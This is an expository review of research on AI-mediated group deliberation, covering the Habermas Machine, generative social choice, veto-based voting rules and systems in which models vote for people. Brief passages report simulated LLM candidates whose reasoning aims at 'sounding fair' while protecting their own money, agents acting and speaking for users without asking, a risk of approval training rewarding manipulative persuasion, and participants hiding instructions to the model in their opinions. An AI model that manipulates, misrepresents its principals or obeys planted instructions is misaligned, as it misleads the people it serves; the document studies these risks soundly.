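The researchers also tested whether the statements reflected a group's own opinions or were merely agreeable to anyone. The system sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling them. Those members rated the quality of the resulting statements about the same, but their agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so what people wrote did affect the result.

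Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that combining scores has the drawback of assuming that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, which may reward people who exaggerate. They also report that the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement of the statements than any other part of the system.

### Human mediators and the value of critiques

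To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the Habermas Machine.

Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and questions gave an estimate of 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.5% to 61.4%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. But participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

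The researchers also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. The raters considered the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which the machine scored higher.

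The mediators were trained amateurs, and this experiment had no critique stage, so it shows only that the machine wrote somewhat better first drafts than they did. A mediator who could read critiques and revise the statement might have done better.

Critiques improved the machine's statements. Across three other cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised winning statement to the original winner 64% to 68% of the time. People may value a text more once they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the statements that participants then ranked. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques mattered.

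### Agreement within groups

Before and after each session, participants rated their agreement with position statements such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three main cohorts, the group agreement score rose by about 8 points on average. The score rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, so the average change is equivalent to about one person switching in every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

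In 30% of rounds, participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they reported no change. In two thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written.

The researchers then asked whether just seeing other people's views would have had the same effect. Another 372 people, in 75 groups, rated each other's written opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. These participants had no conversation, although the article's summary describes them as having "directly exchanged views". The result therefore suggests that group statements increase agreement more than separate opinions do, but it doesn't show that the Habermas Machine increases agreement more than an ordinary discussion would.

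The groups that rated opinions also had no critique stage, which might have explained the difference. But the experiment with human mediators had no critique stage either, and its groups converged to a similar extent in rounds where the mediator's statement won. This exploratory finding suggests that people moved closer after reading a good statement written for their group, whether a person or a machine had written it.

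### Majorities and minorities

A system trained to win approval could just repeat what most of the group thinks. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a text encoder, a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded a sentence agreeing with the position and one disagreeing with it, and drew a line between the two. They estimated the stance of other texts from where they fell along that line. They then calculated which weighted mixture of the members' opinions best matched the stance of the group statement.

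People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a combined weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. It seems that the initial statements leaned towards the majority and the revised ones took some of the minority's objections into account.

The encoder is fairly imprecise, since a written opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with the position. The weights are also averages, and Chooi and colleagues point out that they guarantee nothing to the minority in any particular group. The Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, though other voting rules can protect minorities better.

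Opinion moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, even though the revised text gave the minority extra weight. Between the first and last surveys, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together a representative group of ordinary people to consider a public question. To test the system in a similar setting, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Unlike a normal assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

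The main results held up. Participants again preferred the revised statements, and group agreement rose by a similar amount. On five of the nine questions, opinion also shifted in a consistent direction across the groups:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
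| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The analysis was exploratory, and the evidence was strong for the first two shifts but marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, the change turned a minority into a narrow majority, which could matter a lot if a government acted on the result. But every group used the Habermas Machine, so there is no way to tell how far opinion would have moved in an assembly without it.

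### Better reasons or a persuasive text

People may have converged because they came across good arguments they had not considered. They may also have been swayed by a fluent text presented as the group's view.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether a slant in the machine's statements could explain the changes. Groups in the citizens' assembly that saw more statements on the "agree" side were not significantly more likely to move towards agreement (P = 0.152). In the main cohorts, groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further towards the majority (P = 0.37). These results are evidence against a simple slant, though the first comes from a fairly small sample.

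A balanced statement can still persuade people, either by presenting one side's argument more skilfully or by giving dissenters the impression that everyone else already agrees. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that a system that can persuade could learn to argue manipulatively. They did not train their model to change anyone's mind, but training on approval may still encourage persuasion, because participants rank a statement after reading it. If two statements describe people's existing views equally well, the one that also wins them over will rank higher.

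The researchers also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more her later position reflected the others' original views. They infer that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift their perspective. But the same pattern would appear if some people were easier to persuade than others, since they would be more likely both to endorse the statement and to change their position.

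Groups converged similarly after reading human-written statements, which suggests that the AI had no special persuasive power. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view in the surveys, although people don't always notice what has influenced them. To test this further, researchers could give some groups a statement based on another group's opinions and see whether their views shifted as much. They could also ask people for their views again a month later, since the surveys recorded positions only at the end of the session.

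In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though their opinions on policy stayed the same.

### Objections to consensus as a target

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes several critiques of the Habermas Machine from 2025. One, from Volpe, is that the project misinterprets the philosopher it is named after. Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as a result that deliberation should be organized to produce. Optimizing for agreement may therefore conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

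Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, and two oppose it because they think 16-year-olds lack the judgement to vote. All five might endorse a statement that young people deserve a greater say and that schools should teach more about politics. By the system's measure, this would be a success, even though nobody had answered anyone's argument and the group was no closer to a decision.

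In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues define common ground less ambitiously, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement can also record where a group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for further discussion.

This is a good defence of using the statements as a starting point. But nothing in the system specifically rewards a draft for stating a disagreement clearly, and a vaguer draft will win if the reward model predicts that members will rank it higher. Volpe's objection therefore still applies whenever someone treats high endorsement as proof that a group has deliberated well.

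Palomo Hernández argues that the optimization target, the training data and the method of combining preferences all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The researchers chose to reward approval, screened out questions that might provoke offensive comments, and ended the process after one round of critiques. Human facilitators make similar choices, often without writing them down, and the Habermas Machine's voting rule is at least explicit and easy to replace. The reward model is harder to defend on these grounds because participants could not see or correct its predictions of their votes.

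Tessler and colleagues now propose showing people those predictions so that they can correct them. Zaghouani also proposes linking every clause of a group statement to the opinions behind it and letting participants challenge the wording. To check a link, the system would remove an opinion and generate the clause again, much as Bakker and colleagues left out members' opinions to see whether leaving them out mattered. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint to be tested, not a finished system.

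Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue more broadly that such systems treat political conflict as a technical problem. They think this depoliticizes public questions and bypasses the organizations, such as parties and unions, that normally mediate between citizens and the state. The experiments give some support to this concern, because participants could not replace the question with a better one, look for allies or refuse to compromise until they got something in return.

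Tessler and colleagues reply that the statements are proposals for people to revise or reject, and that the system is not meant to produce binding policy. Whether this reply is enough depends on who uses the statements. A government could present one as the public's unanimous view and use it to justify a decision it had already made, a risk that Bakker and colleagues raised in 2022. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistical results and argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

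### Participation, equality and quality

The 2026 paper considers whether AI mediation could ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard for a democratic process to include many people, treat them equally and have them think carefully about the issue, all at once. A mass vote achieves the first two but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly achieves the last two but includes few people.

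Language models can now process far more text than Chinchilla could, so a single system might take in thousands of opinions. But Tessler and colleagues warn that the statements could become bland, and that people would find it hard to check whether a model had invented some of the opinions in its summary. They suggest working in layers. For example, 1,000 residents could form 100 groups of ten. The system would look for agreement within each group, then among clusters of ten groups, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. This remains a proposal, since the original experiments tested groups of no more than five.

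Each member has one vote in the simulated election, but a member whose preferences the model predicts badly has less influence than the others. Language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The system also assumes that people are sincere. A participant who learned how it worked might write a more extreme opinion than she held, to make the model predict that she would reject moderate drafts.

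The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group that shares a mistaken belief may get a well-written statement of it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could supply balanced information, or help people clarify their own views before they meet.

### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues tested a form of this last idea in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an experiment published in October 2026. Their AI wrote no group statement. They analysed data from 1,173 people in the USA, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police.

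Everyone first read a neutral introduction to the policy. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

- In 128 groups, each member chatted with an AI that asked what she thought, what she actually knew, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change her mind.
- In 132 groups, members answered similar questions in writing, without AI.
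- In 131 groups, members watched an unrelated video.

The three members of each group then discussed the policy in a text chat. The researchers scored the quality of the discussions with an established index, which covers criteria such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus.

Discussions were better after the AI chat than after the video (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations) or after solitary writing (0.27). About 62% of the groups that had used the AI scored above the median video group. Solitary writing made no detectable difference. The benefit of the AI chat appeared in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposing sides, but not in the other 88.

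The same language model conducted the reflection chats and did the scoring, so it might have favoured arguments it had helped people develop. To check the scores, the researchers compared them with a second model's and had people review a sample of 108 messages. They report that the scores were reliable.

The AI chat affected when people revised their opinions, but not how much their opinions changed overall. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The video groups caught up during the discussion. By the end, the average change was about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in all three conditions, and its direction did not differ. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people.

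These results also matter for interpreting the Habermas Machine, because even the video groups, which had no help from AI, moved closer together by talking. During the discussion, the distance between a group's two most opposed members shrank by 0.56 points after the AI chat, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues report that opinions converged in all three conditions, but not whether the differences between conditions were statistically significant.

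In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, people who only read each other's opinions did not converge. The two studies used different questions, countries and measures, so their results are not directly comparable. But live discussion may produce some of the convergence seen with the Habermas Machine. An experiment that randomly assigned groups to one or the other would show how much the machine adds.

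## Voting rules for choosing among machine-written statements

Classical voting theory assumes a short, fixed list of candidates, but a language model can always write another draft. Even the best of the drafts put to a vote may be worse than one the model would have written next. The Habermas Machine generates 16 drafts for each simulated election and shows people four winners. Chooi and colleagues ask whether those numbers are enough, and how to define "enough".

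In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues describe two obstacles. First, voters cannot choose an option that nobody listed. The 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, offered no compromise between staying in the European Union and leaving it. Second, nobody can collect votes on statements that don't exist yet, so someone has to predict how people would vote. The researchers look for guarantees that also cover statements nobody has put to a vote.

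### How the Schulze method works

Suppose nine people rank three statements:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so there is a majority cycle. The Schulze method resolves it by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, and C's strongest chain to A is its direct win, with a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct win has a strength of 6 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5. A therefore wins.

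Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that, under this method, moving the winner up a ballot cannot make it lose. Tessler and colleagues chose the method for its independence of clones, which keeps identical drafts from splitting the vote. Strictly, clones are statements that every voter ranks next to each other. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczynski and Szufa, 2024), only one other well-established method has both properties.

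But two drafts from a language model are rarely exact clones. If even one voter ranks a third draft between them, the guarantee no longer applies. Chooi and colleagues cite an election in which near-clones change the result.

The method does not protect minorities either. A statement that five of the nine people rank first wins even if the other four rank it last.

### Representing a group with several statements

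Fish and colleagues avoid the search for a single statement. Their method, generative social choice, produces a slate of statements that may contradict one another, each representing an equal share of the participants. It relies on two kinds of query to a language model:

- A **discriminative query** predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A **generative query** takes a set of people and a number *r*, and asks for the statement whose *r*th-highest rating within the set is as high as possible. If *r* is 20, the twentieth most enthusiastic supporter should like the statement as much as possible.

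To represent 100 people with five statements, the process first runs a generative query for all 100 with *r* = 20. It adds the resulting statement to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who like it most, and removes them. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This condition requires that if at least 20 of the 100 people would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, at least one of them is matched with a statement on the slate that she rates 5 or higher. The same holds for every other rating level and every possible statement, including statements nobody has written.

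To prove this, consider the first round in which the process removes a member of this group. The whole group was still present when that round began, so the generative query could have returned the statement they all rate at least 5. It must therefore have returned a statement that at least 20 people rate at least 5. The process removes the 20 people who like that statement most, so everyone removed in that round, including the group member, rates it at least 5.

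This protects a group from being ignored completely, but the other 19 members could still be matched with statements they like less. A stronger condition would require that there be no statement that every member of a large enough group prefers to their own match. Fish and colleagues show that this condition cannot always be met.

A generative query must also include information about everyone in the set, which is difficult because a model can read only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. The proof uses contrived preferences, in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like. If preferences have more structure, queries about random samples are enough, and the sample size does not depend on the number of participants. But the required sample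 grows with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so a slate of five contributes a factor of 625.

### A slate on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. They recruited 100 US residents, balanced by gender and 2020 presidential vote, to answer open questions and rate five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the queries. Of the five resulting statements, three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

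A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the average rating was 5.31. Only one person rated their assigned statement below 3 ("well").

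The same people also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written directly from the first sample's responses, without the selection process. Of these people, 78 felt excellently or exceptionally represented, and the average rating was 5.15. The six-person difference between the two slates could easily be chance. Matching people to statements raised the ratings of both slates, since the average rating of all ten statements by all participants was only 2.74. The experiment is weak evidence that the selection process produces better statements than a simple prompt, though it is good evidence that five statements can cover most views on abortion.

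The researchers also looked for groups large enough to object. On their own slate, at most five people would all have been better served, as the guarantee defines it, by the same statement from the other slate. On GPT-4o's slate, the number was nine. A violation requires 20, so neither slate failed this check, but it covered only five rival statements per slate, and the guarantee applies to all possible statements.

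To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of each participant's five ratings from GPT-4o and had it predict the missing one. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

### Word limits and imperfect queries

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. With 100 people and 100 words, each person in effect controls one word, so a 20-word statement needs at least 20 supporters. If 90% of participants share one view, statements of that view take up 90% of the slate.

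The guarantee still holds in a weaker form when the model makes mistakes. If the model's predicted ratings are wrong by up to β points, and the statements it writes fall short of the requested rating by up to δ, a group's representation can be up to 2β + δ points worse than the exact guarantee allows. If the model also finds statements with only 80% of the support that the best ones would have, a group must be 25% larger before the guarantee covers it.

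Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee a loss below 2β + δ. This is a serious limitation because β is the largest error, not the average. An error of 1 point would allow a loss of 2 points on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4o's largest errors in the abortion study were presumably well above 1, since its average error was 0.93. In simulations with random errors, however, the slates were much more proportional than in the worst case.

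The researchers then tested a working version, PROSE, on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on 41 residents' comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's slates had a higher average rating than those of each of four simpler methods on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. However, GPT-4o rated the slates instead of people, using a different and more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE used for its own predictions.

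Ratings from the two prompts were only weakly correlated. Boehmer and colleagues present this difference as a safeguard, since PROSE could not simply optimize the score used to judge it. However, both prompts were supposed to predict the same people's opinions, so the weak correlation suggests that at least one predicted them badly.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to chatbots that answer contentious questions by consulting simulated people. Out of perhaps 1,000 simulated people, the method picks about ten whose answers should represent a whole country. The number of people to simulate grows only with the logarithm of the population. If a fifth of the population would value some unselected answer at a certain level, at least two of the ten selected answers must each be valued that highly by someone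 in that group. In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method met this condition more often than random selection or standard clustering. But the tests checked the selected answers against the other simulated people, so they do not show whether the answers represented real people.

### The proportional veto core

A slate is of little use to a group that needs to agree on one text. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) try to make a single statement fair as the model writes it, by treating the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) as a collective decision. Chooi and colleagues still choose among finished drafts but change the voting rule. They use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

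A group of voters can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that every member of the group prefers to it, and

share of all statements in the set > 1 − share of all voters in the group.

The core consists of the statements that no group of voters can block. For example, 40% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of statements to it, and that set contains more than 60% of all the statements.

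Suppose five people discuss traffic on a shopping street. Draft A proposes closing the street to cars, and the other four drafts propose milder measures. Three residents and two shop owners rank them as follows:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 3 residents | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 shop owners | C, B, D, E, A |

A beats every other draft by 3 votes to 2, so it wins under the Schulze method. But the shop owners, who are 40% of the voters, can block a draft if they prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it, and they prefer 80% to A. The residents can block a draft if they prefer more than 40% of the drafts to it. Nobody can block B, because the residents prefer only A to it and the shop owners prefer only C, which is 20% of the drafts in each case. B and C are both in the core. D and E are not, because all five people prefer B and C to them.

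The number of similar drafts matters here, unlike under the Schulze method. If the model writes three more near-copies of A, there are eight drafts, and the shop owners can no longer block the best version of A because they prefer only half of the drafts to it. The residents can now block B because they prefer all four versions of A to it.

Chooi and colleagues defend this feature on the grounds that a statement's rarity indicates that it is extreme. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them much like a single statement, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto rule, any group of more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if they prefer the neutral statements.

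But this gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the model, because a model that mostly writes drafts for one side weakens the other side's veto. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the drafts. They suggest using a model without the later training that seems to shift political views, or generating drafts from the viewpoints of randomly selected voters.

### Finding a statement in the core

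When a model can generate an unlimited number of statements, the probability that the next draft belongs to a set replaces that set's share of all statements. The exact core can then be empty. For example, if everyone prefers each statement in an endless series to the one before it, all the voters together can block any statement in the series.

Chooi and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, ε, and let a group block a statement only if

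share of statements > 1 − share of voters + ε.

A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, and the best possible value is 0. Draft A in the original example has a critical ε of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

For any positive ε, the statements in this looser core always make up at least a share ε of what the model writes. With a tolerance of 0.1, a batch of 30 drafts therefore contains at least one of them with a probability of over 95%. It takes many more drafts to tell which one it is. The researchers' algorithm works by elimination:

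1. The model writes a large number of drafts.
2. The algorithm picks a voter at random and removes the remaining draft that she likes least.
3. It repeats the second step until only one draft is left.

To see why this works, suppose some of the selected voters all prefer a certain set of drafts to the winner. The winner was still available when each of these voters removed a draft, so they must each have removed one they liked even less. None of the drafts they removed are in the set they prefer, so that set is too small for them to block the winner.

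This argument covers only the voters whom the algorithm selects. The five original drafts require four removals, and about 13% of the time residents make all four and A survives. Larger samples make such outcomes less likely. The number of drafts required grows roughly with 1/ε² but does not depend on the number of voters. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, because it takes a large sample to distinguish a population split 51 to 49 from one split 49 to 51.

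The formal guarantee requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many removals for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success. No voter could read thousands of drafts to find her least favourite, so a system on this scale would have to rely on predicted preferences.

### How common voting rules compare

Far smaller samples worked well in the experiments, which used simulated voters. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini wrote 100 statements from the viewpoints of different fictional people and ranked them as 100 such people might. Each voting rule had access to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. Chooi and colleagues then calculated the winner's critical ε for the full 100 voters and 100 statements. The averages were:

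| Method | Abortion | Range over the other five topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0108 |

(The veto rule was a relative of the elimination algorithm. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, while plurality simply picks the one with the most.)

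Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic, probably because a statement can get the most first-place votes even when many other voters dislike it. The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule, but on average it still came close to the core with these simulated voters, despite its failure in the street example. The case for replacing it in the Habermas Machine therefore rests more on principle than on observed harm. Tessler and colleagues themselves note that a different rule could give minorities more weight.

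Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement of its own. They conclude that these statements did better than the Schulze method's winners, but their figures clearly support this only for abortion. On policing, one of the four prompt versions did better than the Schulze method and another tied with it. On the other four topics, the Schulze method did better than every prompt version.

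The model did much worse when all the simulated voters were conservatives. On abortion, its statements had an average critical ε of 0.28 when it was given only the topic, and 0.20 when it was also given 20 statements and the voters' rankings of them. A random statement scored 0.18, and one chosen by the veto rule scored 0.0013. Descriptions of the voters lowered the model's average only to 0.11. A model may therefore write a reasonable compromise for the general population but a poor one for a particular group.

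People may not like a statement that is in the core. The rule protects each group from the statements it most dislikes, and a bland text may pass because nobody minds it much. Many statements can also have a critical ε of 0. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing whichever of these has the highest Borda score, which would favour statements that people rank highly.

### What the guarantees depend on

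All these guarantees depend on accurate predictions of what people would approve of. If a model consistently mispredicts what members of a minority would approve of, it will use up their veto on the wrong drafts or match them with statements that do not represent them. This can happen even if the model's average accuracy across a sample is high. Participants might also hide instructions to the model in their written opinions, a risk that Fish and colleagues say developers must address before any high-stakes use.

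The approaches differ in what they require of the model as a writer. Generative social choice assumes that the model can find the best statement for any set of people. GPT-4o was poor at picking out people who might agree, so Fish and colleagues formed the groups by clustering and used the model only to write the statements. They could not compare its statements with the best possible ones, but in random groups of four, one generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time, judged by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member. The best of four generated statements did so 79% of the time.

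Chooi and colleagues need the model only to write drafts, which is much easier, but their guarantee holds only relative to the statements the model tends to write. If the model almost never proposes a certain compromise, the winning statement can be in the core even though everyone would have preferred that compromise.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a check in which participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the machine's slate. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a large group that it failed to represent. This check would use real votes instead of predicted approval and would catch a bad slate whenever a participant had written something better, but it would miss a better statement that neither the model nor any participant had thought of.

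## Elections in which models vote in place of people

Democratic AI and the Habermas Machine use predicted votes to narrow the options, and then people vote on those that remain. In other systems, a model of each person votes in that person's place, and a voting rule combines the models' choices.

### Two early designs

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system for dilemmas that arise too quickly for anyone to consult the public, such as whom a self-driving car should hit if its brakes fail. They used 18.25 million choices between pairs of accidents, made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 choices per person. Their method learns a model of each visitor's preferences and merges them into a single model of society's preferences. When a car faces a dilemma, this model predicts how people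 would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. The researchers intended the system only as a last resort, for cases that neither the car's technical abilities nor the law can resolve.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, kept each person's model separate. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food, on how to decide which organization receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff built models of their own priorities. The models ranked the possible recipients, a Borda count combined the rankings, and staff received the result as a recommendation with an explanation. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the joint algorithm trustworthy and fair. On past data, the algorithm distributed donations more equitably than human dispatchers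 had, with no loss of efficiency. But Lee and colleagues found that the way a model is built may influence the beliefs it records, so participants' confidence in their models does not prove that the models vote as they would.

Because WeBuildAI counts separate rankings, people's disagreements survive until the vote. In the self-driving car system, the merging step has already settled most of them. The summary model gives each option an average score, μ, and assumes that individual judgements scatter around it in a bell curve. The share of people who prefer option *a* to option *b* is then

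Φ(μ*ₐ* − μ*_b*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 50% if the scores are equal and 84% if *a* scores one point higher. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with such a model, the option with the highest μ at least ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalizes an option for moving up a ballot.

Plurality and the Borda count both qualify, so they agree here, although they pick different winners in the earlier example with 21 voters. The researchers think this solves the problem of choosing a voting rule. However, the rules agree only because a single scale cannot represent the patterns of disagreement that make them differ, such as a majority cycle. The important choice is how to merge the models before any vote.

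*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other ways of defining the better option, including majority preference. It also warns that people must not be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times, a practical concern for votes collected on a public website.

### Language models that elect a tax planner

The simulated workers in the AI Economist had no say in who set their taxes. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, built a similar economy out of language models and let them hold elections. Each worker is a copy of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that gives it an age, an occupation and opinions about tax. Workers choose how many hours to work, pay tax on what they earn, and receive equal shares of the revenue. Another copy of the model, the planner, sets the tax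 rates. It tries to maximize the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, which gives more weight to the poor. The models' parameters never change, so they improve only by using the record of earlier choices and results in their prompts.

In the version with elections, the workers elect the next planner by majority vote at the end of each tax year. Every candidate publishes a tax schedule and the reasoning behind it. One sample platform promises a flat 18% rate on income between $47,000 and $160,000, funded by a two-point rise on income above $1 million. According to the published reasoning, this would protect the candidate's own money for reinvestment "while sounding fair to the median voter".

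Karten and colleagues describe one run with three workers and one with 100. In the small run, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. The researchers call this a textbook "tyranny of the masses".

As with the earlier majority cycles over money, such an alliance should be fragile, because the worker left out could offer one of the other two a better deal. That worker apparently never managed to. This may be because candidates could offer only a tax schedule that applied to everyone, not a private payment, or because a small language model is bad at bargaining.

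In the run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Each new planner reset the tax rates, and welfare jumped under an unusually good schedule and drifted under a poor one. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when people's preferences differ. They also write that democratic turnover stabilizes long-run outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with such frequent changes. There was only one run of each size, so either pattern could be due to chance.

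The runs are also weak evidence of how people would vote. The entrepreneur's prompt includes the view that higher taxes feel like a punishment for success, and the teacher's includes the view that the wealthy should pay more, so their votes partly repeat their instructions. Real entrepreneurs and teachers disagree among themselves. The researchers assembled the characters from separate statistics on age, occupation and other traits, which only approximates how these traits combine in real people. They did not compare the elections with human ones. The model was presumably trained on many accounts of majorities exploiting minorities, and may have reproduced that pattern.

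### Representatives that users can correct

Habermolt is a public website where each voter is an AI agent acting for a real person. Its name combines the Habermas Machine with Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analysed the platform when it had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and saves parts of the answers in a text file, which serves as its memory. If the user picks a discussion topic, the agent interviews her about it before writing an opinion on her behalf. The agent can also join discussions without asking her. It checks for new ones at intervals she has set and writes opinions for those that its memory seems to cover. The agents also write the candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method determines the winner from the rankings.

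Discussions have no fixed end, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. A late statement therefore starts at a disadvantage against any winner that most agents rank in their top half.

Users can edit the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statement their agent wrote. A weekly email shows each user one recent action that another language model has flagged as likely to misrepresent her. But of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Low and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness, because a right to correct an agent protects only those who use it. Some users may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, but others had probably never looked at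 it.

Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes in future, but not what it has already written. A user whose agent has misrepresented her in 30 discussions would have to find and correct all 30 opinions herself. A correction also doesn't show whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed her mind.

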